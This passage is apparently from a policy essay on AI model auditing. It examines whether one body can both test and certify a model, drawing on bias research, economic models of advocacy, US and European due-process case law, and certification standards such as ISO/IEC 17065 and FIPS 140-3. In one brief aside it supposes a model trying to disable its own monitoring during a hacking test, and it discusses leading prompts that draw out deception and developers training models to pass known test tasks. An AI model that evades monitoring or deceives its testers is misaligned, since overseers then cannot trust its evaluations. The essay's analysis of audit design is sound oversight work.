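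An AI tester's choices about prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring can similarly affect the result. Suppose that, in the benchmark of 200 hacking tasks described earlier, a model always solves 29 tasks, has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of another 40, and can't solve the rest. With one attempt per task, it will solve about 31 on average. With 20 independent attempts, its chance of solving each of the 40 harder tasks rises to 64%, and it will solve about 55 tasks on average. If the standard allows no more than 40 solved tasks, the model passes with one attempt per task and fails with 20.

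An honest tester could choose either rule. One attempt may be realistic if a real attacker would be caught after the first failure, and 20 may be realistic if attempts take little effort and nobody is watching. The risk is that testers will be persuaded by the argument that fits the result they expect, and allow one attempt if they expect a safe model or 20 if they expect a dangerous one. Readers of the report may never learn that the tester had a choice. Brundage and colleagues note that public information about AI tests rarely includes the precise test conditions, or enough detail to tell whether somebody softened or withheld negative findings.

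The finding of the interrogation experiment applies to some AI tests better than others. Pressure can make an innocent suspect confess, but repeated requests will not give a model the skill to break into a network. If the scoring is sound, a success in a capability test is good evidence of the capability. The greater danger in these tests is too little effort, since a tester who expects the model to fail may give up early and pass a model that has the capability.

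Tests of a model's behaviour are more like interrogations, because a leading prompt can draw out deception that would hardly ever occur in normal use. A tester who expects bad behaviour can keep changing the scenario until some appears, and then report a tendency that depends mostly on the scenario. The model could then fail when it should have passed. More attempts and stronger prompts improve a search for dangerous skills, but they may exaggerate how often a model misbehaves.

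Automated testing has two advantages over a mock trial: a computer can record every prompt and answer, and another tester can repeat the test on the same version of the model. Neither is possible with a witness whose memory has changed after a leading interview. These advantages depend on someone having the access, time and money to check.

Experiments may also understate the problem, because participants usually spend about an hour on an invented case and lose nothing if their first suspicion was wrong. An auditor may spend weeks on one model and may already have told colleagues or a regulator what the tests are likely to find.

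### Why an unbiased investigator may stop early

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) offers a non-psychological explanation for partisan investigation. It considers how to motivate people to look for evidence when nobody can verify how hard they searched or write a contract that pays for the evidence itself, so the reward can depend only on the decision that follows. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the core argument that two pieces of conflicting evidence cancel out, so an investigator who finds both earns the same as one who finds neither.

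In a simplified version, a regulator can approve an AI model for wider release, withdraw it, or leave the present restrictions in place. There may be evidence for approval and evidence for withdrawal. Looking for either kind takes effort K and succeeds with probability x. If only one kind turns up, the regulator follows it. If both or neither turn up, the regulator keeps the present restrictions.

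First suppose that two advocates do the work, one for each side. The advocate for approval earns a wage w only if the regulator approves the model. This requires the advocate's own search to succeed, with probability x, and the opponent's to fail, with probability 1 − x. The expected reward must at least cover the effort:

w × x(1 − x) = K, so w = K / (x(1 − x)).

Now suppose that a single investigator is responsible for both searches and earns w if the regulator changes anything. One search produces a change with probability x. Two searches produce a change only if exactly one of them succeeds, which has probability 2x(1 − x). The second search therefore raises the chance of a reward by 2x(1 − x) − x, or x(1 − 2x), and that increase has to pay for the additional effort:

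w × x(1 − 2x) = K, so w = K / (x(1 − 2x)).

With x = 0.3 and K = 1, the figures are:

| | Two advocates | One investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Wage when the decision earns one | 4.76 each | 8.33 |
| Chance of earning it | 21% each | 42% |
| Total expected pay | 2 | 3.5 |

The total effort costs 2 in both cases, so the single investigator is paid 1.5 more than the effort costs. The extra pay is necessary because the second search can lose the reward as well as earn it. In 21% of cases the first search fails and the second earns the reward. In another 9% the first succeeds and the second loses the reward. The second search therefore raises the chance of a reward by only 12 percentage points, compared with 21 for an advocate.

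The problem grows as evidence becomes easier to find. At x = 0.45, the single investigator's expected pay is 11, while the combined expected pay of two advocates is still 2. Once x reaches one half, the second search is at least as likely to lose the investigator the reward as to earn it, and no wage will persuade one person to do both searches.

This calculation assumes that the investigator commits to both searches before seeing any results. In practice, testers see results as they arrive. If the first search finds nothing, the investigator will do the second, because at a wage of 8.33 it brings an expected reward of 2.5 and costs only 1. But an investigator who has found evidence on one side will stop, because a second discovery could only lose them the reward. Even an unbiased investigator would do this, as someone attached to a theory might. The regulator could try paying more for leaving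 the restrictions alone than for changing them, but the investigator could then collect the higher wage by doing nothing. Under these assumptions, no reward based only on the decision will persuade a single investigator to keep looking after finding evidence on one side.

Advocates have a similar difficulty if they can see each other's results. Beniers and colleagues divide the search into two periods and find that an advocate may give up once the opponent has found evidence, since the best remaining outcome is the status quo. To keep that advocate working, the regulator has to reward the status quo, which means sometimes paying advocates who have found nothing. It is cheaper to have one side search first and then set the other side's reward in light of the result. With the figures above, the second advocate would earn 3.33 for cancelling the first side's evidence or, if there was none, for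 winning outright. Each side's expected pay again equals the cost of its effort, but the process takes longer or leaves each side less time to search. An AI audit would have this form if the developer first presented a safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe enough, and an opposing case about the system's risks followed.

### When advocates lose their advantage

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the regulator cannot pay for each piece of evidence. If it could, a reward of K/x, or 3.33 in the example, would make each search worthwhile whatever the other search found. A single investigator's expected pay would then be 2, the same as the combined pay of two advocates. Paying for evidence may work better for AI models than in lawsuits, because another laboratory can sometimes rerun a test and confirm the finding. Somebody would still have to decide which findings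 deserve payment, or the investigator might submit many trivial ones.

Advocates may have an advantage even then. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that can pay for information as well as for the decision, and finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, perhaps because someone who already cares about the result needs less money to look for evidence. Such people exist on both sides of debates about AI, but a committed critic of a developer may be hard to trust with the developer's confidential information.

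A more serious weakness is that advocates may hide what they find. A developer's team that discovers a way around the model's safeguards while gathering evidence for approval has no reason to report it. If the opposing team finds nothing, the regulator will wrongly conclude that there is no evidence of danger. An impartial investigator has less reason to hide the discovery, but may still be tempted to if their pay depends on the decision.

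A single investigator who can discard one of two conflicting findings costs less to employ, because a second search no longer puts the reward at risk. In the example, the necessary wage falls from 8.33 to 4.76 and total expected pay from 3.5 to about 2.43. But in the 9% of cases where evidence exists on both sides and the investigator finds both, the regulator sees only one side and changes a policy that should have stayed the same.

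Beniers and colleagues describe earlier work by Milgrom and Roberts in which a decision-maker who understands the parties' motives can draw conclusions from what they leave out. If a developer could easily have run an obvious test but reports no result, the adjudicator has some reason to suspect that the result was bad. An adjudicator who lacks the technical knowledge to notice the missing test cannot make that inference and depends more on an opponent to point it out.

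Other economists reach different conclusions about the two procedures, depending on their assumptions. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin finds that hearing both parties is strictly better than relying on the arbitrator's own investigation, even if the investigating arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, find that neither procedure is always better. In their model, the adversarial court compares the most favourable evidence that each party can produce, while the inquisitorial court takes a neutral average. The parties know more, but the neutral investigator has no reason to select extreme results.

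That trade-off describes AI testing reasonably well. To learn whether a model can ever do something dangerous, an adjudicator needs the most extreme successful result, which a determined opponent is well placed to find. But estimating how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use requires a fair sample, and evidence selected by rival advocates could be misleading.

The reward in these models can be something other than money. An auditor paid the same fee for any conclusion might still gain attention from an alarming report, or future work from a favourable one. Auditors have an incentive to stop early whenever a clear conclusion benefits them more than a careful finding that the evidence is mixed. Payment by the developer creates a separate bias towards one particular conclusion.

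### Fixing the plan before the tests

Preregistration means writing down a study's questions, methods and decision rules before seeing any results. An AI auditor could do this without handing the verdict to another organisation. For the hacking benchmark, the plan would specify the exact model version, tasks, prompts, tools and number of attempts. It would also state how to score a partial success, when testing stops and how many solved tasks the standard allows. The auditor would date the plan and lodge a copy where it could not change the text unnoticed.

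In the earlier example, this would force the auditor to choose between one attempt and 20 before knowing that the choice decided the verdict. It would also limit how many chances a tester has to find what they expect. Suppose an auditor runs ten independent tests for bad behaviour, each with a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a well-behaved model. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. If the auditor reports only the test that raised the alarm, readers will take the finding much more seriously than they should. A registered plan lets readers see that there were ten tests and can set a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests.

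Preregistration can also reduce the incentive problem. If the plan requires searches for evidence on both sides and the logs confirm that they took place, a client can pay for the work instead of the outcome. Much of Dewatripont and Tirole's result depends on the assumption that the client can't do this. But while it is easy to check from the logs that the auditor made 20 attempts at every task, it is harder to tell whether the prompts were any good, so a lazy auditor can still register a weak test and carry it out exactly as planned.

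Palumbo (2000), in *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition*, argues that interested parties should gather the evidence when the decision-maker has wide discretion, because they have reason to object to an abusive decision. When strict rules limit that discretion, a neutral person can gather the evidence and report it truthfully, but the rules ignore details that would have improved some decisions. On this view, an AI auditor with a vague standard has more need of opposing parties than one with an exact pass mark.

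AI testing often produces unexpected results, so banning every unplanned test could do more harm than good. If a tester looking for hacking skills notices that the model is trying to disable its own monitoring, they should investigate. A sensible rule would let testers explore freely but require the report to separate planned results from later discoveries. Before an unexpected finding affected the verdict, the auditor could write a second plan and test for the behaviour again under new conditions. The auditor should still be able to warn people about an urgent danger before the second test is complete.

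If the auditor published the full plan in advance, the developer could train the model to do well on those particular tasks. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should protect their criteria against this kind of gaming, but also be free to define their own measures and adjust the scope of an audit as issues emerge. The auditor can meet both aims by publishing the questions and the pass mark but keeping the individual tasks secret until after the audit. The auditor can deposit a sealed copy of the tasks, or publish a digital fingerprint of the file, so that others can later check that the tasks did not change. Whoever holds the copy only has to store it and record its date, and does not have to judge the model.

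Two easier habits could help with decisions that no plan can settle in advance. Before reading the final results, the adjudicator could write down reasons why the leading theory might be wrong, as O'Brien and Ellsworth asked their participants to do. The people who score ambiguous answers could also work without knowing which model produced them or what the investigator expects. Neither habit is guaranteed to work, and experiments with ways of reducing bias in criminal cases have had mixed results. An auditor could at least measure the effect of the second habit by giving some of the same answers to other scorers who know the investigator's theory and comparing the two groups' scores.

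## What does the law demand of bodies that investigate and decide?

American and European law both let one institution investigate a case and decide it. They are stricter about one person doing both, and they often require that a court be able to hear the case afresh before a penalty becomes final. Most of these rules apply only to governments. A private AI auditor is bound mainly by its contracts, by a duty of fair procedure that applies unevenly, and by antitrust law.

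### One board or one person

In 1973 Wisconsin's medical licensing board investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee. It suspected him of practising under a false name and letting an unlicensed doctor work at his clinic. The board heard witnesses in a closed session, where Larkin's lawyer could be present but could not cross-examine anyone. It then announced a second hearing, at which Larkin could contest the evidence and the same board would decide whether to suspend his licence. A federal trial court stopped that hearing, ruling that the board could not fairly decide charges it had investigated.

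In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the trial court and held that letting the same body investigate and decide does not by itself violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Anyone who objects must overcome a presumption that the officials are honest, and must show that the arrangement creates an intolerable risk of bias under "a realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness".

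The Court reasoned that a first finding and a final one answer different questions. Judges issue arrest warrants and then preside at the trial, and nobody thinks an acquittal shows that the warrant was a mistake. The bail research described earlier counts against this argument, because judges who had refused bail convicted more often. The Court did accept that a first finding would be a serious problem if it prevented fair consideration of the evidence at the later hearing.

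Wisconsin's board also separated its functions more than it first appears. According to its lawyers, an employee had gathered the evidence and a state attorney had presented it. The Court considered this helpful but not essential. After losing in the trial court, the board began assigning each new case to one member for investigation and keeping the other members out of the investigation. A small AI auditor could copy this internal separation at little cost.

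*Pangburn v. CAB* (1962), an air accident case that the Court cited with approval, is closer to AI auditing. The Civil Aeronautics Board had published a report blaming a crash on pilot error and then heard the pilot's appeal against suspension. A federal appeals court allowed this, partly because Congress had ordered the board to investigate every civil air accident. On that reasoning, a public agency could publish a worrying evaluation of a model and still rule on the model later.

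Larkin had relied on *In re Murchison* (1955), in which a Michigan judge questioned witnesses in secret as a "one-man grand jury", accused two of them of contempt, and then tried and convicted them himself. The Supreme Court overturned the convictions, partly because the judge had probably relied on his own impression of the secret session, which the defence could not test by cross-examination. An AI tester who votes on a verdict could likewise rely on impressions of the model that are not in the written report.

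*Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) shows that a prosecutor's role in a case can disqualify them from judging it decades later. In the 1980s Ronald Castille, then district attorney of Philadelphia, approved a request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Almost thirty years later, as chief justice of Pennsylvania, Castille joined the court in reinstating Williams's death sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that a judge may not hear a case in which they earlier had "significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision". The state argued that Castille had only spent a few minutes on a short memo. In its opinion, available on FindLaw, the Court responded by citing Castille's boast, while running for judicial office, that he had sent 45 people to death row.

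Castille's vote had not decided the outcome, but the Court sent the case back anyway, because a judge can influence colleagues during their discussions. An audit panel therefore could not defend its verdict just by showing that it would have passed without the investigator's vote.

Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, complaining that the majority relied on "proverb rather than precedent", as quoted by SCOTUSblog. It is also unclear how far the ruling extends. At agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, the commissioners vote to bring charges and may later rule on them. *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* argues that *Williams* casts doubt on this practice, but the Court did not discuss agencies, and most lawyers still read *Withrow* as permitting it.

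In a case summarised by the law firm Severson, a California court similarly found it unconstitutional for the state's motor vehicle department to have the same hearing officers argue for suspending drivers' licences and decide whether to suspend them. The court accepted that one agency may do both if it assigns the two tasks to different people.

### The exemption for licences

In 1937 a presidential committee recommended completely separating the people who investigate for federal agencies from those who decide, according to the Department of Justice (1946). Congress required only a partial separation in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Under section 554(d), as reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, employees who investigate or prosecute a case may not advise on the decision in that case or a factually related one, though they may appear as witnesses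 or lawyers in public proceedings. The official who hears the evidence may not work under the investigators' supervision or privately consult anyone about a disputed fact.

The rule separating investigation from decision does not cover the heads of the agency, who can approve an investigation, receive its results and make the final decision.

Applications for initial licences are also exempt. The Act defines a licence broadly, to include a "permit, certificate, approval" or other form of permission (LSU Law, *Statutory Supplement*, 2015). If Congress required a federal agency to approve AI models before release, the approval would probably count as a licence, and the engineers who tested a model could then help write the decision on it. Another provision lets an agency issue a tentative decision on an initial licence without first getting a recommendation from the official who heard the evidence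 (GovInfo).

There is a reasonable case for this exemption, because nobody has accused an applicant of wrongdoing and the agency may need its most knowledgeable staff to understand the application. But the previous section's evidence on bias applies to any tester who expects a model to fail, even if nobody has made an accusation. A refusal could also cost a developer far more than many fines.

The exemption would cover the first approval but not a later attempt to revoke it, so a developer could have stronger protection against losing permission than against being refused it. New versions of a model would be harder to classify. Officials who interpreted the Act soon after it passed thought the exemption should also cover a licence holder's request to modify a licence, because an airline's application for a new route raises much the same questions as its application for its first. On that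 view, an agency could use the looser procedure for every model update.

Under a less familiar exception that could matter more, Section 554 does not apply at all when a decision rests "solely on inspections, tests, or elections". Congress had in mind decisions such as grading grain, checking a ship's seaworthiness and examining would-be pilots. The Attorney General's Committee on Administrative Procedure had explained in 1941 that a formal hearing adds little in such cases, because the inspector who tested the grain would still supply the decisive judgment and another skilled test is a better check than a lawyer's questions.

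That reasoning suits a benchmark with a fixed method and an exact pass mark, but it is much weaker when the adjudicator must decide whether solving 31 of 200 hacking tasks makes a model dangerous, or whether the tester should have allowed 20 attempts at each task. Competent grain inspectors largely agree about how to grade grain, whereas AI testers still disagree about methods, and a hearing would expose those disagreements.

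Even without these exemptions, section 554 applies only if another statute requires a decision on the record after a hearing. Congress could create an AI regulator without requiring such a hearing. It could also write stricter separation into the regulator's own statute.

### The SEC and its own judges

The SEC closely resembles the body that critics of a combined auditor describe. Its commissioners authorise charges, its enforcement division prosecutes them, and one of its own administrative law judges can hear the case. The commissioners can review the judge's decision. A court can review the commissioners' decision but must accept their factual findings if the record sufficiently supports them. The SEC can also sue in federal court, and in 2010 Congress let it seek fines from many more people in cases before its own judges.

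Newspapers soon reported that the SEC won more often before its own administrative law judges than in federal court. The table gives its success rates against defendants who contested the charges, taken from several *Wall Street Journal* counts and from *Are the SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased?* (Velikonja, 2017). A summary by ABI includes the *Journal*'s updated figures.

| Count | Period | Before SEC judges | In federal court |
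|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | Fiscal year 2012 | 90% | 75% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Fiscal year 2013 | 100% | 63% |
| *Wall Street Journal*, updated | October 2010 to September 2015 | 86% | 70% |
| Velikonja | Fiscal years 2007 to 2015 | 90% | 88% |

Velikonja collected enforcement actions against 10,967 defendants and found two faults in the newspaper's comparison. The SEC tends to lose insider trading and accounting fraud cases more often, wherever it brings them, and it brings most of them in court. The newspaper also left out cases that federal judges decided by summary judgment, without a trial. Judges resolve most SEC cases that reach a decision this way. Either controlling for the type of case or including summary judgments made the gap disappear.

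This does not prove that the SEC's judges were impartial, as Velikonja acknowledges. The SEC chose where to bring each case. It could win 90% of the time with strong cases before a fair judge, or with weaker cases before a friendly one. For the same reason, we can't tell whether the French detention judges were impartial from the fact that they approved about 90% of requests, or whether an AI auditor was impartial if it passed nine models in ten.

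Other evidence mildly favours the SEC. Its inspector general found nothing to substantiate allegations of bias, according to a 2016 post from the law firm Burr. Zaring read five years of the judges' opinions for *An Empirical Study of the Record of the SEC's ALJs* and concluded that they were unbiased. Zaring had also filed a brief on the question in a Supreme Court case.

The SEC's internal separation did fail in another way when badly configured databases let enforcement staff open confidential memos by the staff who advised the commissioners on their decisions, as the SEC (2023) admitted. Cosgrove (2023) reported that the SEC dismissed proceedings against 42 people and firms. An AI auditor with separate testing and decision teams could make the same mistake with a shared folder, so it should check who can open files as well as who attends meetings.

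A year later, the Supreme Court limited the SEC's power to impose penalties itself in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024). One of the agency's judges had found that George Jarkesy, an investment adviser, committed securities fraud, and the SEC had fined him $300,000. The Court ruled 6–3 that he was entitled to a jury under the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees one in many civil cases. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the dissenting justices would let Congress concentrate the roles of "prosecutor, judge, and jury" in the executive branch. But the decision depended on the type of penalty and on how closely the charge resembled traditional fraud. It did not overrule *Withrow*, and a developer refused a license for a model would not obviously have the same right to a jury.

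According to Justice Neil Gorsuch's separate opinion, the SEC gave Jarkesy 700 gigabytes of data, which would take two people working twelve-hour days four decades to read. The judge allowed him ten months, then obtained another six months to write her own decision because the case was so large and complex. An AI developer, or a critic who wants to challenge a pass, could face a similar mass of test logs.

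*Jarkesy* seemed to threaten the penalty schemes of many other agencies, but the Court upheld one in June 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had investigated phone companies over the sale of customers' location data, found them liable and issued penalties, including about $57 million against AT&T. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that this was lawful because the orders were not binding. If a company refuses to pay, the government must sue and prove its case to a jury, which gives no weight to the FCC's findings.

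The carriers had paid and gone to appeal courts that defer to the FCC on the facts. They objected that defying their main regulator would harm them and that the jury trial might never happen, since the government has five years to sue. The Supreme Court rejected these objections, partly because the FCC cannot use an unpaid order against a company in other proceedings. But customers and investors can still react to the order, so an AI developer with a legal right to a fresh hearing could lose most of its business before the hearing took place.

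### Full review in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. In *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights considered the forgery trial of Albert De Cubber. An investigating judge who had questioned him in the case later sat as one of the three judges who convicted him, a combination of roles that French law forbids.

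The Court saw no reason to doubt the judge's honesty, but still found a violation. The judge had studied the case in detail before the trial, through a secret inquiry that gave the defence little chance to respond. De Cubber could reasonably fear that the judge had already formed an opinion. The Court also rejected the argument that a later appeal had fixed the problem, because an ordinary criminal court must itself be impartial.

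The rule is looser for administrative and professional bodies. In *Menarini v. Italy* (2011), Italy's competition authority had investigated a maker of diabetes tests, found that it had fixed prices, and fined it €6 million. The Court treated the fine as criminal under the Convention because it was severe and meant to deter. It still allowed one authority to both investigate and decide, because the company could challenge the decision in a court with "full jurisdiction", meaning the power to overturn it on the facts as well as the law.

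The judges disagreed about whether the Italian courts had really exercised that power. Six of the seven were satisfied that they had, because the courts had checked the authority's reasoning, its technical assessments and the size of the fine. The seventh, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, objected that Italian judges could not replace the authority's technical assessment with their own. In a dispute over an AI model, the technical assessment would often be the only issue, and an appeal court that could only ask whether the auditor's methods were reasonable would leave that issue to the auditor.

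The European Commission, which also enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, has long both investigated and decided competition cases. Its officials demand documents and search company offices. If they think a company has broken the law, the Commission sends it a statement of objections setting out its evidence and provisional conclusions. The company can then read most of the file, including evidence in its favour, but not other firms' business secrets or the Commission's internal papers.

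The company replies in writing and can ask for an oral hearing. A hearing officer, who works outside the competition department, runs the hearing and settles disputes about access to the file. The officer reports on whether the procedure was fair but does not decide the case. The competition department then drafts a decision and consults national authorities, and the full body of commissioners adopts it. A fine can reach 10% of the company's worldwide turnover.

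Critics complain that the officials who investigated usually also write the decision, and that the commissioners who adopt it seldom attend the hearing. The Commission added more internal checks after EU judges annulled three of its merger bans in 2002. It created the post of chief economist and began using panels of officials from outside the case team to look for weaknesses in the team's argument. This is similar to asking investigators to think of reasons why their favoured suspect might be innocent, but the panels give that task to other people.

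Companies can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, which examines the facts and the law and can cancel, reduce or raise the fine. The court considers the objections the company raises and does not repeat the investigation. Judges used to defer heavily to the Commission on complex economic questions, but in *KME v. Commission* (2011) the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission's discretion does not excuse judges from reviewing its decisions in depth.

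That review can be thorough and still come too late. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for using rebates to keep out a rival. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022, largely because of errors in the Commission's economic test, and the Commission lost its final appeal in 2024. If a developer waited that long for permission to release a model, the model would be obsolete by the time permission came.

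### What binds a private auditor?

Constitutional due process rules generally restrain governments, not private organisations, even powerful ones. In *NCAA v. Tarkanian* (1988), the main governing body for American college sport had investigated a basketball coach, found violations and pressed his public university to suspend him. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the association was not acting as the state. If a state designates an independent verification organization, that might strengthen the argument that the organization exercises public power, but regulation or official approval alone does not usually make a private body part of the government.

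The most direct control is therefore the contract between auditor and developer. It can require notice of provisional findings, time to reply, a separate decision-maker and an outside appeal. It can also cap the auditor's liability or let the auditor withdraw a certificate at will. A developer with many auditors to choose from can bargain over these terms, while one that needs a particular certificate may have to accept whatever the auditor offers. People harmed by an unsafe model are not parties to the contract and normally cannot enforce it.

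Some courts also impose a common-law duty of fair procedure. In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life* (2000), an insurer had removed a doctor from its preferred provider lists under a contract that let it do so without giving a reason. California's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that an insurer with enough power over doctors' livelihoods must act fairly, whatever the contract allows. In *Applebaum v. Board of Directors* (1980), a California court found a private hospital's procedure unfair partly because doctors who had investigated a colleague also helped review their own findings. These cases protected individual professionals, and courts may be less willing to help a large AI company.

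American courts also require fairness from accreditors, the private bodies whose approval schools and colleges often need for their students to receive federal aid. But the courts usually defer to the accreditors' expertise. In *Professional Massage Training Center v. Accreditation Alliance of Career Schools and Colleges* (2015), a trial judge restored a school's accreditation and awarded it more than $400,000. An appeals court reversed the ruling because the judge had in effect decided the case afresh, instead of asking whether the accreditor had followed a fair process and had enough evidence in its record. If courts treated an AI auditor the same way, the auditor would have the final say on most technical disputes.

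English courts have gone further in treating some private bodies as public ones. The Takeover Panel, which had no statutory powers at the time, wrote the rules for company takeovers, interpreted them and investigated breaches. In *Ex parte Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that judges could review its decisions because it performed a public function with the government's support. The court said they would do so cautiously, and usually after the event, to avoid disrupting the market.

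Antitrust law can impose a much heavier penalty. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a private association, publishes a safety code for boilers that most US states had written into law by the 1970s. Volunteers from industry helped interpret it. One of them, John James, was an executive at McDonnell & Miller, the leading maker of devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. A smaller company, Hydrolevel, had begun selling a rival device with a time delay and had won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

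James was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and prepared a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay was acceptable. ASME passed the letter to Hardin, who drafted the answer himself. The reply, sent on ASME's stationery, implied that such a device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code. When Hydrolevel complained, the subcommittee, which James now chaired, confirmed the earlier interpretation.

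Hydrolevel sued, and in *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that ASME was liable for what its volunteers had done with its apparent authority, even though they had acted for their own employers and ASME had gained nothing. A jury had awarded $3.3 million, before the tripling that antitrust law requires, but an appeals court ordered the damages recalculated. The Court reasoned that liability would push ASME to prevent such abuse, since ASME was best placed to supervise the people who spoke in its name.

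The problem at ASME was a competitor's influence over the decision, and separating investigation from judgment would not have removed it if James had still helped decide. AI auditors that borrow experts from developers run a similar risk when those experts interpret the standard for a rival's model. Antitrust law gives auditors a strong reason to exclude them from that work. A developer that loses sales because a rigged audit wrongly failed its model may be able to sue. But because antitrust law protects competition rather than safety, nobody has an antitrust claim over a false pass that harms no competitor.

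## How do other fields separate testing from certification?

Most certifiers do not let the person who tested a product decide whether it passes, but they often keep both jobs inside one organisation. Where a separate government body decides, as with encryption products in the United States, vendors have waited about a year for an answer. Appeals mainly help companies that failed, so people who think a product should not have passed have few ways to challenge it. Formally separate roles can still overlap in practice, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX, where many of the people checking the aircraft for the regulator worked for Boeing.

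### The rule for product certifiers

ISO/IEC 17065 is the international standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services. The *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021) from IAS, an American accreditation body, sets out the standard's requirements clause by clause.

Certification under the standard has three stages. The first is evaluation, in which the certifier's staff or an outside laboratory test the product. The certifier must tell the client about every failure, and the client can fix the faults and go through further tests. Next, at least one person who took no part in the evaluation reviews all the results. Finally, a person or committee that also took no part in the evaluation grants or refuses the certificate, and must give reasons for a refusal. The same person can review the results and make the decision, so a certifier needs only two people to keep evaluation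 separate from the later stages.

ANAB's *Product Certification Accreditation Program*, guidance from another American accreditor, explains that the rule applies to each application separately. An engineer can test one company's product and decide whether to certify another's. Two colleagues could therefore take turns judging each other's work, which might make both reluctant to object. The standard leaves it to the certifier to identify and reduce such risks.

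According to ANAB, the reviewer must check whether the tests were suitable and adequate, as well as their results. For the hacking benchmark from earlier sections, the reviewer would have to confirm that the model solved 31 tasks and also judge whether one attempt at each task was enough. The reviewer must also have full information about the evaluation and cannot rely on an existing certificate instead. But the evaluators write most of that information, so the reviewer may not learn about a test the evaluators never thought to run.

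The standard is stricter about who may decide than about who may test. A certifier can outsource the evaluation, even to the client's own laboratory if it manages the work in a way that justifies confidence in the results, but it must make the certification decision itself. An AI auditor following the standard could therefore use a developer's test results but would remain responsible for the verdict.

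The standard also requires a documented appeals process. Someone who was not involved in the certification must decide the appeal or approve the outcome, and that person must not have worked for the client or advised it in the previous two years. The certifier does not have to send appeals to an outside body. Some certifiers add a further check. Under NQA's *Appeals Process* (2021), a manager with no earlier involvement approves the provisional outcome, and an independent board then reviews it.

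Under ISO's definitions, only the supplier of a product can appeal, while anyone else can complain. An uninvolved person must decide both, but the certifier has to tell a complainant the outcome only "whenever possible". The certifier must also keep most of what it knows about the client confidential, so someone who suspected that a product had wrongly passed would usually have to make their case without seeing the test results.

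Whether or not anyone appeals a decision, each certifier must have a committee or similar mechanism that represents the main interested parties and advises on impartiality. If the certifier's managers ignore this advice, the committee can go to the authorities or the accreditation body. A similar committee at an AI auditor could give customers and public-interest groups some influence without a vote on any particular model.

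### Private laboratories and government validators

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. A vendor lists the security claims it wants to prove, often following a template for that type of product. According to the Common Criteria Portal, independent licensed laboratories then test the claims, and a separate body issues the certificate. A certificate therefore means that the product met the claims on its list, which may not cover the attack a buyer fears most.

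In the United States, the National Security Agency runs the certification body, which checks that the laboratories' results are correct and follow its policies, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the defence department's internal watchdog. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Canadian Common Criteria program requirements and procedures for testing laboratories* explains that in Canada a government centre approves the commercial laboratories and acts as the certification body. Thirty-five countries belonged to the mutual recognition arrangement by July 2025, so a mistaken certificate can mislead buyers outside the country that issued it. The arrangement requires the certification body to have a procedure for handling a vendor's or laboratory's dispute over a decision, but that procedure can be internal.

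A private company can be the certifier. atsec issues certificates under the European Union's version of the scheme and advertises commercial certification as often faster and more flexible. Its *IT Evaluation & Assessment* shows that it also tests products under the scheme. When a company tests some products and certifies others, each product still has a separate tester and certifier. If one company did both for the same product, the roles could be separated only within that company.

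Separate organisations can still miss the same flaw. In 2017, researchers led by a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic revealed that a widely used encryption library from the chipmaker Infineon generated weak keys. Products containing the library had passed both Common Criteria certification and US cryptographic validation. The flaw affected roughly 750,000 Estonian identity cards. The researchers had no part in certifying the chips, and found the flaw by noticing a pattern in the keys the chips produced.

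US cryptographic validation provides the best measure of how much time a second organisation adds. When federal agencies encrypt sensitive information, they generally need a product whose encryption component, or module, meets the FIPS 140-3 standard. A private laboratory tests the module and sends its report to a programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Government reviewers read the report, question the laboratory and validate the module if the answers satisfy them.

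In early 2026, CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* reported that the previous 30 validations had averaged 348 days. The backlog had still fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. Reviewers had to read hundreds of pages of technical documents, some in unsearchable files, and the NIST laboratory responsible had lost about 89 employees in a year.

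Most of the delay came from waiting for a reviewer. One Amazon module waited 329 days for its review to begin, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. The review then took 25 days, and the laboratory and the government spent another 23 resolving comments. A better-staffed programme could have kept the second check and still finished in under two months.

In a presentation from a testing laboratory, Lawlor (2025) estimated that the whole programme had about 15 people. In September 2025 the programme had a backlog of 236 modules, and it had issued seven validations in August and September combined. At that pace, the backlog would have taken more than five years to clear.

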